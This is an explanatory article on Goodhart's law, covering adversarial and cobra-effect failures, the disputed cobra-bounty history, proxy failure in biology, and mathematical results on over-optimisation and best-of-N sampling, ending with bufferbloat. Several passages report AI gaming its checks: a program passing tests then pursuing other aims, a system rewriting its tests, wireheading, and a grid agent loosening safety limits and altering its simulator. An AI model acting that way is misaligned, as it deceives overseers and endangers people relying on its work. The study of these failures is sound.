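The fourth type involves an *agent*, someone with their own goals whose actions affect the regulator's results. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit a metric they know about from those who change their behaviour because the regulator has offered them a reward.

They call the first case *adversarial misalignment* and connect it with Campbell's law. In their model, the regulator selects for M = G + X, where X is the discrepancy. The agent knows this and selects beforehand for its own goal multiplied by X. To see why it would multiply, suppose that a network company will buy whichever router scores highest on a speed test. A rival's router scores 7 and gives service worth 7. Another maker has three designs:

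| Design | Service | Overstatement in the test | Test score | Maker's profit | Profit × overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 7 | −1 | 6 | 4 | −4 |

Design A would win the sale but earn the maker little, and C would earn more but lose to the rival, so the maker offers only B. The company buys B for its score of 8 and gets the worst service on the market. The company had only announced how it would choose, which did not make the maker any greedier.

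In AI, a search over possible programs may itself produce the adversarial agent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough space of programs will contain some that follow adversarial strategies. Such a program could pass developers' tests as part of its strategy and pursue something else afterwards, so the tests would not reveal the problem.

The second case is the *cobra effect*. The regulator changes what the agent wants, usually by paying for a high score, so that the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus M. The agent then looks for causes of M that the regulator never considered. If a provider starts to pay its engineers for fast test results, they may run every test at four in the morning, although the time of day had not mattered when tests ran at random hours. Similarly, an AI system rewarded for passing a set of software tests might rewrite the tests. Manheim and Garrabrant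 also allow for a milder version, in which agents only select, as when the engineers test just the lines they expect to be fast.

To avoid adversarial failure, Garrabrant suggested keeping the proxy secret from the people it is used to judge, but admitted that secrecy is unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary. Garrabrant also admitted that this kind of failure is very difficult to avoid and that very little is known about how to do it.

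### The doubtful history of the cobra effect

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial India. In the story, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released their stock when the government cancelled the scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant introduce the story as a "supposed situation", and *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), a column in the Indian news magazine The Week, says there is little historical evidence for it.

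*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, uses archival records to examine the rumour that people bred cobras to collect a government reward. In 1872 the government of Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 in March 1873. In May 1873, after paying out £15,728 in a year, the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper report that September mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but added that there seemed to be no limit to the number they could catch. In 1877 officials in Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no case of it. Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that breeding was "highly improbable", and its secretary knew of no cobra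 that had ever bred in captivity. Villagers did collect snake eggs and keep them until they hatched to claim the reward, which may be how the rumour began.

The group found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It isn't a neutral source, since it wants people to stop using the term, and missing records don't prove that nobody bred cobras. But its evidence is much better than any offered for the story, which the economist Horst Siebert made famous in a 2001 book.

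The rat bounty in Hanoi is a safer example. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) takes its account from a historian's study. In 1902 the city first paid for whole rats, then for tails when the heaps of corpses became a nuisance. When the city ended the scheme, people released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

### Disputes over the four types

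*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to Garrabrant's original list, makes the most direct criticism, arguing that regressional effects are not part of Goodhart's law. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person is rarely the best player. A coach who picks by height will usually miss the best player, but height has not become a worse measure because the coach used it. The post would reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond those expected from any imperfect measure.

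In the example with equal variances, each extra point of M predicts half a point of G however high the score, which supports the objection. But the correlation between M and G falls from 0.71 over all options to about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent by score, because those options differ little in M and still differ a good deal in G. By that standard the relation has weakened. The post mentions this drop but says Garrabrant probably did not have it in mind. For someone making a choice, the constant half-point gain probably matters more than the drop in correlation, since picking the highest score is still the right decision.

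The post also argues that the adversarial class is too broad, because it could include both an executive who inflates reported earnings to get a bonus and a simulated robot that learned to leave the room it should have been exploring. Leaving carried no penalty and ended the exercise with a score of zero, while staying usually lost the robot points. These problems need different fixes, because the executive corrupted the information that the company relied on, whereas the robot reported everything accurately and responded to badly chosen rewards. Manheim replied that the adversarial class was less clear than the others and needed more work, and proposed that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

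The types of failure can overlap because regressional and extremal failures are defined by statistics, and adversarial ones by who is involved. The engineers who test at four in the morning are adversaries, but they also intervene causally on the metric, and the router maker exploits the same discrepancy that causes regressional effects. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the types often occur together, and nobody has shown that the types cover every case.

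Demski and Garrabrant discuss *wireheading*, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal. This case is hard to classify. It could be extremal, because only actions with extreme scores seize the signal, or causal, because seizing the signal breaks its connection with what the designers wanted. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether it is a fifth type.

The types are most useful for choosing a remedy. Collecting more speed tests reduces regressional error but doesn't stop engineers from choosing when to run them. Demski and Garrabrant add that the types tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation becomes stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A designer who has dealt with the early types may therefore not expect the later ones.

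### Proxy failure in brains, evolution and institutions

John and colleagues argue that a single process, which they call *proxy failure*, underlies all these cases and others well beyond economics and AI. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, and neither the regulator nor the agents need a mind. The regulator can be a government, a market or a population of peahens.

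On this account, pressure towards failure arises only when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to affect the proxy that do not affect the goal equally. A broadband provider can replace worn cables, which improves both its speed score and its service; answer support calls promptly, which improves only the service; or favour speed-test traffic, which improves only the score. Rewarding the score is meant to encourage the provider to replace cables, but it also encourages it to favour test traffic, perhaps using staff taken from support. John and colleagues observe that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to take the fewest resources. They see the four types as a useful breakdown of how the pressure works.

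Regulators cannot escape the pressure by giving up proxies. Hanoi could not keep a running count of its live rats, and even a count would not have shown whom to pay. Regulators also cannot foresee every consequence of what they reward, and those that must rank options consistently need, in effect, a single scale.

Their new example is the brain, where dopamine, a chemical messenger, works as a rough signal of how valuable an action or object is. The brain strengthens the connections behind actions that produce a lot of dopamine. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking the drug, while food, company and work lose their appeal. This happens without any part of the brain intending to cheat. The biology is well established, but whether addiction counts as a failure depends on what the goal is. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that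 addicts' actions reveal their preferences, and on that view nothing has failed.

A peacock's tail may have begun as a sign of health that peahens used to choose mates. Once peahens preferred larger tails, males that had them produced more offspring whether or not they were healthier. John and colleagues describe a *proxy treadmill*, in which agents find easier ways to produce the signal and regulators respond by demanding more of it or adding new requirements. As a result, signals tend to grow larger and more elaborate. Some remain informative, and biologists disagree about how reliable such signals generally are.

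Pressure to optimise a proxy can be held in check when neglecting the goal threatens survival. A peacock whose tail is too large will not survive. A company may judge its sales department by revenue, while the department judges its staff by the number of calls they make, so staff cut calls short to make more of them. If sales suffer enough, the company will go bankrupt, and that risk gives managers at every level a reason to step in. John and colleagues expect failure to last longest where the regulator faces no similar pressure, as in some public institutions.

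In one of the twenty commentaries published with the article, the biologist Peter Nonacs objected that a peahen's real goal may be to have attractive sons, in which case a huge tail serves that goal perfectly. John and colleagues replied that failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and conceded that for any system one can find a goal by which nothing has failed. Unless the goal is fixed in advance, then, almost any outcome can be described as proxy failure or as success, and the theory rules out very little.

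Tuomas Pernu thought the language of goals and agents was misleading and preferred control theory, the mathematics of systems that steer themselves towards a target. He pointed out that addiction is a success when measured against the dopamine system's own goal, and proposed judging each case by the goal of the larger system around it. John and colleagues answered that a target is another name for a goal. They also doubted that the larger system should always take priority, since a market can raise profits by getting people addicted.

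John and colleagues changed their account in response to two other commentaries, one by Jakob Kapeller and co-authors and one by Milind Watve, which described academic measures that are poor for reasons unrelated to anyone optimising them. They now distinguish *open* failure, where the proxy was poor to begin with, from *closed* failure, where optimising the proxy makes it worse. The two can require opposite responses. When another commentator complained that quotas for women in Western institutions do nothing for women elsewhere, John and colleagues classed this as open failure and suggested using quotas more widely. In a closed failure, relying more on the proxy would usually make the problem worse.

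John and colleagues were less willing to extend the theory to deliberate misunderstanding. Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers gave the example of a child who is told to put the tablet down, places it on a table and keeps watching. The parent's request was clear and involved no number. John and colleagues preferred to limit the theory to proxies that can be measured on a scale, so that the mathematics of optimisation still applies.

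That mathematics is mostly still missing. John and colleagues say that existing models are specific to their fields and that it is unclear what a general one would look like. They also acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their suggestion that proxies and goals are less likely to coincide in more complex systems. Narrower predictions are possible, however. In the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), John's co-author Oliver Braganza describes a model that predicts how judging scientists by their publications affects the sample sizes of published studies. Researchers have known since the 1960s that samples in some disciplines are too small to give accurate results, and Braganza thinks selection by publication measures is a key reason why this has not changed.

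## When does harder optimisation do harm, and when is it harmless?

There is no general model of proxy failure, but researchers have worked out in some detail the narrower problem of what happens to the goal as someone selects more strictly for a high proxy score. Their answers range from steady improvement to complete loss.

The most pessimistic answer is that optimising a proxy effectively enough makes performance on the goal much worse than not optimising at all. This claim, known as the *strong version of Goodhart's law*, comes from machine learning and generalises from *overfitting*. A developer trains a model to make fewer errors on a fixed set of examples, as a proxy for making fewer errors on new ones. At first both kinds of error fall. Later the model starts to learn accidental features of the fixed set, and its errors on new examples rise, sometimes enormously, while its errors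 on the fixed set keep falling.

Overfitting isn't inevitable, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point out that modern neural networks usually predict best when they are very large and fit their training examples perfectly. In some cases, errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as training continues. The strong version therefore describes one possible result of optimisation, so it is useful to ask what conditions produce it.

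### Four possible outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible effects of harder optimisation into four cases. They keep only the options whose proxy score M is above a threshold m, then examine how the average goal value and the correlation between goal and proxy change among those options as m rises.

| Outcome | Average goal | Correlation with the proxy |
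|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its highest possible value | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its highest possible value | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the highest | Not specified |
| Strong | Falls to its lowest possible value | Not specified |

The definitions overlap. A correlation that stays positive at every threshold but shrinks towards zero satisfies both of the first two rows, and every strong case also counts as weak.

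### Normal discrepancies

Suppose that the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed with mean 0, that the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1, and that the two are unrelated. For large m, the average goal is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Here the formula gives 0.8m, so options that score above 20 are worth about 16 on average, and options that score above 40 are worth about 32. Meanwhile the correlation falls as about 4.5/m, to roughly 0.2 and then 0.1. This is the benign outcome.

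A score above 20 would almost never occur, since it is about nine standard deviations from the mean. The same distributions give these results for less extreme selection:

| Options kept | Average goal | Average goal if selecting on the goal itself | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top 1 per cent | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| Top one in a million | 8.9 | 9.9 | 0.35 |

Selecting on the proxy always achieves 89 per cent of what selecting on the goal would. As with regressional effects, the falling correlation is no reason to stop, because stopping would give up real gains.

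Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that a link between the goal and the discrepancy doesn't change this outcome, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. They also find that positive covariance lowers the average goal at a given threshold, because the discrepancy then makes up more of each high score. But positive covariance spreads out the scores, so more options pass the threshold. For a selector who keeps the top 1 per cent, a covariance of 1 raises the average goal from 4.8 to 5.0, and a covariance of −1 lowers it to 4.6.

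The proviso about variances matters because stricter selection can make results steadily worse even when nothing is heavy-tailed. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the discrepancy has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m. However, this proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, which a designer could discover before optimising anything.

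### A heavy-tailed discrepancy

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. It is never negative, and each extra unit of value makes an option about 2.7 times rarer. The discrepancy follows a *power law*, a heavy-tailed distribution, with a scale of 1 and a shape of 3. It is never below 1, and its chance of exceeding a larger number x is 1/x². The largest discrepancies also tend to belong to the least valuable options.

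For very large thresholds, the average goal falls as 1/m². At m = 10 this formula gives 0.01, but it is not yet accurate there, because a few excellent options still get through. Working directly from the two distributions gives:

| Threshold m | Options kept | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | 1 |
| 5 | 6 per cent | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 per cent | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.25 per cent | 0.0025 |

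In the strong outcome, moderate selection improves the goal, but stronger selection then destroys almost all of it. AI developers can easily reach the levels of selection at which this happens. For example, best-of-N sampling keeps only the highest-scoring of N answers, which is less than 1 per cent of them when N is above 100.

Extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values. One option in 100 has a discrepancy above 10, but only about one in 22,000 is worth more than 10. An option with a very high score is therefore far more likely to be badly overrated than to be very good.

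That alone would not push the average goal below its starting value of 1. It falls below 1 because, in this model, low-value options are far more likely to have large discrepancies, so selecting for a large discrepancy means selecting nearly worthless options. The chance of a discrepancy above 10 is practically zero (e⁻⁹⁹) for an option worth 1, but 37 per cent for an option worth 0.01.

Majka and El-Mhamdi report, surprisingly, that the goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. With a shape parameter of 5 instead of 3, it falls as 1/m⁴. This result again depends on comparing equal thresholds. Under very strong selection, the average goal in their model roughly equals the share of options kept, whatever the shape, so a lighter tail does no extra harm when the same share is kept.

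### What the tail does on its own

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier studied discrepancies that are independent of the goal. In most of their cases, the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so a random pick is worth 0.5 on average. If selection keeps only options that score above m, an option worth 1 passes when its discrepancy is above m − 1, while an option worth 0 needs a discrepancy above m. The table shows how many times more likely the option worth 1 is to pass.

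| Distribution of the discrepancy | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 17 | 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x proportional to 1/x³ | 3.4 | 1.4 |

If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the good option's advantage grows without limit, so the highest scores almost always belong to the best options. If it is exponentially distributed, the advantage stops growing, and so does the average goal value, which settles at about 0.58 when the discrepancy averages 1 and about 0.90 when it averages 0.1. Beyond that point the correlation is exactly zero, and more selection wastes effort but does no harm.

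If the discrepancy follows a power law, the advantage disappears, because a discrepancy of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99. A score above 100 therefore gives almost no information about the goal. The average goal first rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average for a random pick.

Once harder selection starts to lower true value, score and true value become negatively correlated among the selected options. In the power law in the table, discrepancies above any number x average 1.5x. Suppose that only options scoring above 10 are selected. A worthless option (value 0) must then have a discrepancy above 10, so those selected score 15 on average. A perfect option (value 1) needs a discrepancy above only 9, which averages 13.5, so those selected score 14.5 on average, less than the worthless ones.

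El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this case "strong" because more selection reduces the goal. Under the later definition in Majka and El-Mhamdi, it is only weak, because the average goal returns to 0.5, not 0. The strong version of Goodhart's law from machine learning predicts a result much worse than no optimisation, but an independent heavy-tailed discrepancy can at most cancel everything selection gained, leaving the selector no worse off than someone who picked at random.

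Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the same three-way split for best-of-N sampling with any goal that has upper and lower limits. They also show that stricter selection never lowers the expected goal if the discrepancy is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its probability density never curves upwards. Normal and exponential distributions are log-concave, but power laws are not. For any discrepancy that is not log-concave, there is a goal with just two possible values whose expected value sometimes falls as the score rises.

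El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computer calculations for a log-normal discrepancy, which is heavy-tailed but less so than a power law, suggested that the goal would rise, fall and then rise again to a new high. They warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Gui and colleagues also show that the expected goal under such a discrepancy eventually returns to its starting average, so any second rise would be temporary.

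If the goal has no upper limit, it can have a heavy tail too, and the effect of harder optimisation depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the heavier tail. When both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest scorers approaches 1. The proxy becomes a better guide as optimisation gets harder, because the most extreme scores come from options that are exceptionally good by the goal's own measure. When the discrepancy has the much heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative.

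### How soon the harm arrives

These results describe selection without limit, but a real selector stops somewhere. For a bounded goal with a power-law discrepancy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule that the selector should keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, the selector should keep at least about the top half. At 0.99 it should keep at least the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

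The rule can be far too cautious in other cases. In one of the paper's examples with two power laws, the discrepancy's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, so following the rule would mean keeping at least about one option in 256. But the correlation turns negative only when the selector keeps about one in four million.

Optimisation can also become harmful only beyond the range that anyone has tested. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N sampling with up to 512 answers, drawing the discrepancies from distributions with heavier or lighter tails. With the heaviest tails, quality clearly declined at every level of correlation they tried. With the lightest, quality rose steadily up to 512 answers, although it provably declines eventually. A developer who sees quality rise up to 512 answers cannot conclude that 5,000 would be safe, because most of the answers that would win among 5,000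 are too rare to show up among 512.

### Discrepancies that vary with the goal

Assuming that the goal and the discrepancy are independent makes proofs easier, but there is often no reason to expect them to be. Speed tests on a poor broadband line, for example, may vary more from hour to hour than tests on a good one. A buyer who picks the line with the fastest of ten thousand tests might then be choosing mostly among poor lines that were tested at a good moment.

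In this situation even normally distributed discrepancies can do harm. Gui and colleagues prove that if the spread of such a discrepancy depends on the goal, and is largest at one value of the goal, then unlimited selection leads to options with that value. If that value is low, the result is worse than picking at random. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. In real sets of AI answers, they found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

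Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out roughly where the turn comes when every answer is simply right or wrong. If scores are normal, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

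Suppose that right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average. Harder optimisation starts to do harm at about 3,000 answers if the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, but at about 7 if it is 1.5. The reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one in 73 per cent of pairs in the first case and 71 per cent in the second, so developers who judge reward models by pairwise accuracy would barely notice the difference.

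Accuracy can also fall over the first few samples and then climb towards 100 per cent. This happens if a reward model usually prefers wrong answers but the scores of right answers vary more. Yano and colleagues conclude that the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers determines whether a second sample helps, and the tails of the score distributions determine accuracy as the number of samples grows.

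A heavy-tailed discrepancy between proxy and goal can do unlimited damage if it varies with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has an average of zero and the same variance for every value of the goal, but its tail gets slightly heavier as the goal gets worse. Checking the discrepancy's average and variance, for good options and bad, would reveal nothing wrong. But as selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity, because the most extreme scores come from where the tail is heaviest, which is where the goal is worst.

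El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a less artificial simulated example. A recommender system offers a user one item after another and adjusts to the user's replies, while the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The designers choose the system's settings using a test that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The setting that did best on the test scored 61,099 but delivered satisfaction of only 986, whereas the best available setting would have delivered 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a feedback loop between a system and its users can produce large, rare discrepancies even when nobody has assumed a heavy tail.

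### A theorem about catastrophe

In all these models, someone picks from a pool of options. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an AI agent that knows its environment and always finds the plan with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, as when a developer rewards an agent for curing a disease, however it does so. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about its environment.

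Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One has an untrained network for a brain, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The other is superintelligent and has a randomly chosen goal. It would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result would probably be terrible for people. They set a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes and call any expected result below it catastrophic. The term therefore covers results that are worse than leaving the machine switched off, even if they fall short of ending civilisation.

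Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's true goal that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried, where the chance for each outcome is averaged over the environments the agent might face. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two weighted coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is the expected value of pursuing a random goal plus half the standard deviation. D is large when random goals almost never turn out well.

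Dividing by p accounts for the designer's ignorance of which outcomes will be attainable. In effect, the proxy ranks all outcomes, and the agent brings about the highest-ranked one it can. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent may have to go about a million places down the list, so the top million or so outcomes all need to be acceptable, and the designer needs some information to identify each of them.

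Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes, and a disastrous blackout becomes much more likely. A designer who thought of either trick could rule it out, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

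### How strong the assumptions are

Nobody knows the numbers that determine whether the required information is impractically large. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and the second coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes, roughly the text of a novel. If p is one in 10¹⁵, it needs at least 500 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D is only the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far smaller than the number needed to describe one completely.

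The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad would not help in judging a blackout in the next town. Human values are not independent in this way, and a reward model is useful because it can apply judgements about some answers to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. In this version, p is the chance that the agent can reach a group, which may be much higher than its chance of reaching any one outcome.

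They argue that p would stay small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their argument depends largely on this step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the chance that the agent can reach any of them is still one in a million. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and dividing by p hardly raises the requirement. Real outcomes presumably lie between these two cases.

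Other assumptions concern the agent and its situation. What people value must be unrelated to what turns out to be attainable. Pursuing a random goal must lead to much worse results than doing nothing, which is plausible for a superintelligence that can act freely in the world but much less so for a program that can only edit text files. The agent must also find the exact maximum, whereas real training stops early and never searches every plan. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but they acknowledge that a deployed system with frozen parameters isn't explicitly optimising such an objective. Finally, the proxy must stay fixed, and they propose updating it from human feedback as one way to avoid the problem.

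The theorem doesn't require heavy tails, but it is consistent with the benign results for normal discrepancies because the two make different assumptions about how much information the proxy contains. In the example where the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1, each score carries about 1.2 bits of information about the option's true worth, however many options there are, so a proxy covering a billion options would need more than a billion bits. Marklund and colleagues instead fix the total information and let the number of outcomes grow. If the proxy has too little information, its scores are mostly guesses about the outcomes that a powerful agent can choose from.

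### Why limited capability can help

Marklund and colleagues prove a companion result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. However few bits a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit, optimised to the right degree, gives a better expected result than the best policy chosen in ignorance. The only condition is that the policies an ignorant designer would consider equally good sometimes differ in their actual results.

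In this model the agent starts with an equal chance of following each of those default policies. It then multiplies each chance by e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two policies score 1 and 0, the higher-scoring one has a 50 per cent chance at λ = 0, 73 per cent at λ = 1 and 99.3 per cent at λ = 5. This reweighting gives the best trade-off between a higher proxy score and a KL penalty for moving away from the defaults, but such a penalty may not prevent overoptimisation when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed.

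The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true goal plus independent random noise. As λ first rises above zero, the noise is as likely to push the agent towards a good policy as a bad one. On average, only the part of the proxy that reflects the true goal has any effect, so the expected result improves immediately.

The guaranteed improvement may be tiny. If the multiple is 0.01 and the true values of two default policies differ by 0.2, the expected gain for small λ is about 0.0001 × λ, on a scale from −1 to 1. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a designer's own proxy is suitable. It also doesn't show how far λ can rise before the gain becomes a loss, and a designer who can't measure the goal can't find that point directly by trial.

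## What happened when networked systems were optimised for speed and engagement?

Mathematical models can show that harder optimisation eventually does harm, but not whether real systems reach that point. Internet links, stock exchanges and social media feeds provide some evidence, because engineers have optimised all of them hard for something easy to measure: data carried per second for links, reaction time for exchanges, and clicks and replies for feeds. For an internet link, a short calculation shows where the harm begins.

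### How large buffers slow down a link

Computers send data over the internet in packets. When packets reach a modem or router faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in a *buffer*, a piece of memory that holds the queue. If the buffer is full, the device discards new packets and the sender has to send them again. A bigger buffer loses fewer packets and keeps the link busy, but packets can wait much longer in it. A full 1-megabyte buffer holds 8 megabits, so it adds a delay of four seconds on a link that sends 2 megabits a second. The American researcher Jim Gettys named this problem *bufferbloat* in 2010.

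*Bufferbloat* (Gettys and Nichols, 2011) explains why senders tend to fill whatever buffer they find. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a set of rules senders use to decide how much data to have in flight (sent but not yet acknowledged). A sender keeps increasing this amount until a packet is lost, which it treats as a sign of congestion, and then slows down.

To run at full speed, a link needs only enough data in flight to cover one round trip. At 2 megabits a second and a round trip of 10 milliseconds, that is 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. The table works out what happens on such a link with less data in flight, and with more:

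| Data in flight | Throughput | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 kilobytes | 1 megabit a second | 10 milliseconds |
| 2.5 kilobytes | 2 megabits a second | 10 milliseconds |
| 25 kilobytes | 2 megabits a second | 100 milliseconds |
| 300 kilobytes | 2 megabits a second | 1.2 seconds |
| 1,000 kilobytes | 2 megabits a second | 4 seconds |

Increasing the data in flight up to 2.5 kilobytes raises throughput without adding delay. Beyond that, throughput cannot rise and all the extra data joins the queue. A small buffer soon overflows, and the lost packet makes the sender slow down. A large buffer delays that loss, so the sender keeps adding to the queue. According to Gettys and Nichols, the sender's reaction time also grows with the square of the excess, so a buffer ten times too large, which adds ten times the delay, makes the sender take a hundred times as long to respond to congestion.

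Gettys found the problem at home, where his family kept complaining that the internet was slow. While copying 20 gigabytes of files to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he measured round trips of more than 1.2 seconds on a path that normally took less than 10 milliseconds. At times, 500 kilobytes of data had been sent but not yet acknowledged. The fault had been hard to find because whenever he stopped work to look for it, he also stopped the copying that caused it. Throughout the copying, his connection delivered the full 2 megabits a second he expected.

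Larger surveys showed that his house was not unusual. Gettys and Nichols cite a 2007 study of nearly 2,000 cable and DSL (telephone-line) connections in Europe and North America. Upload queues often held more than 600 milliseconds of data on DSL and generally more than a second on cable. In 2010 a diagnostic tool called Netalyzr found severe excess buffering in 130,000 test sessions, on every kind of broadband. Cable equipment mostly had buffers of 128 or 256 kilobytes, regardless of line speed. A 256-kilobyte buffer takes a tenth of a second to empty at 20 megabits a second, but two seconds at 1 megabit. *A Remote WiFi Performance Tool* (2026) cites a separate study of thousands of homes that found oversized buffers at every provider it measured.

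The buffers grew for understandable reasons. The early internet had too little buffering, and in 1986 a large part of it clogged with packets that senders were resending. Engineers then advised device makers to provide enough buffer for a full round trip, which they took to be 100 milliseconds. Round trips later fell to between 10 and 30 milliseconds as companies moved their servers closer to users, so even a buffer of the recommended size could be three to ten times too large. Makers also sized buffers for a device's top speed, and the buffers did not shrink when it ran slower. Nichols and Jacobson, in *Controlling Queue Delay*, blame cheap memory and a "more is better" mentality.

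*Responsiveness under Working Conditions* (Paasch, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for a new kind of speed test, argues that the industry's choice of measures contributed to long delays on busy lines. The industry reported throughput and the delay on an idle line, which gave vendors a reason to work on those two and neglect the rest. Delay on a busy line was often at least a hundred times the delay on an idle one. This is testimony from engineers who are promoting a rival measure, and they don't compare these vendors with any that buyers judged by other measures. Cheap memory and outdated advice would probably have produced some oversized buffers anyway.

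It is clearer that bufferbloat was not an ordinary trade-off, because a link with an overfull buffer gives up low delay and gains no throughput. In the resource model of displacement, a provider that neglects reliability at least gains speed. Gettys's connection scored perfectly on the measure that providers advertise while it was nearly unusable, so the measure had stopped indicating good service. This is a Goodhart effect, although the evidence is much stronger for the pattern than for the incentive behind it.

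### Shortening the queue

The remedy is *active queue management*, in which a device discards or marks packets before its buffer is full, so that senders slow down early. Engineers had a method for this by 1993, Random Early Detection, and a 1998 internet standards document urged operators to use it. Few did, because an expert had to configure it manually and a mistake could make a network worse.

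Nichols and Jacobson designed CoDel (Controlled Delay) to work without such settings. It measures how long each packet waits instead of how long the queue is. Short waits are harmless, because buffers exist to absorb bursts. But if every packet in a 100-millisecond period has waited more than 5 milliseconds, the queue is more than a burst, and CoDel starts to discard packets, at first rarely and then more often, until the waits get shorter. Unlike a limit in kilobytes, a time limit can suit both slow and fast links. FQ-CoDel adds separate queues for different connections (1,024 by default in Linux) and serves them in turn, so a video call does not have to wait behind somebody else's upload.

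The American cable company Comcast accidentally created something close to a controlled experiment when it issued two versions of the same home modem, one with queue management for uploads and one without. *Improving Latency with Active Queue Management (AQM) During COVID-19* (Flickinger, Klatsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the two during 2020, when many customers were working and studying at home. The queue management used a method called PIE, a relative of CoDel. Most tests on a busy line showed a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds with it, while the average without it was about 250. Comcast did not assign the modems at random, and the researchers worked for the company, which had helped to fund research of this kind. But the devices were otherwise the same, so it is hard to attribute a difference of 8 to 16 times to anything except queue management.

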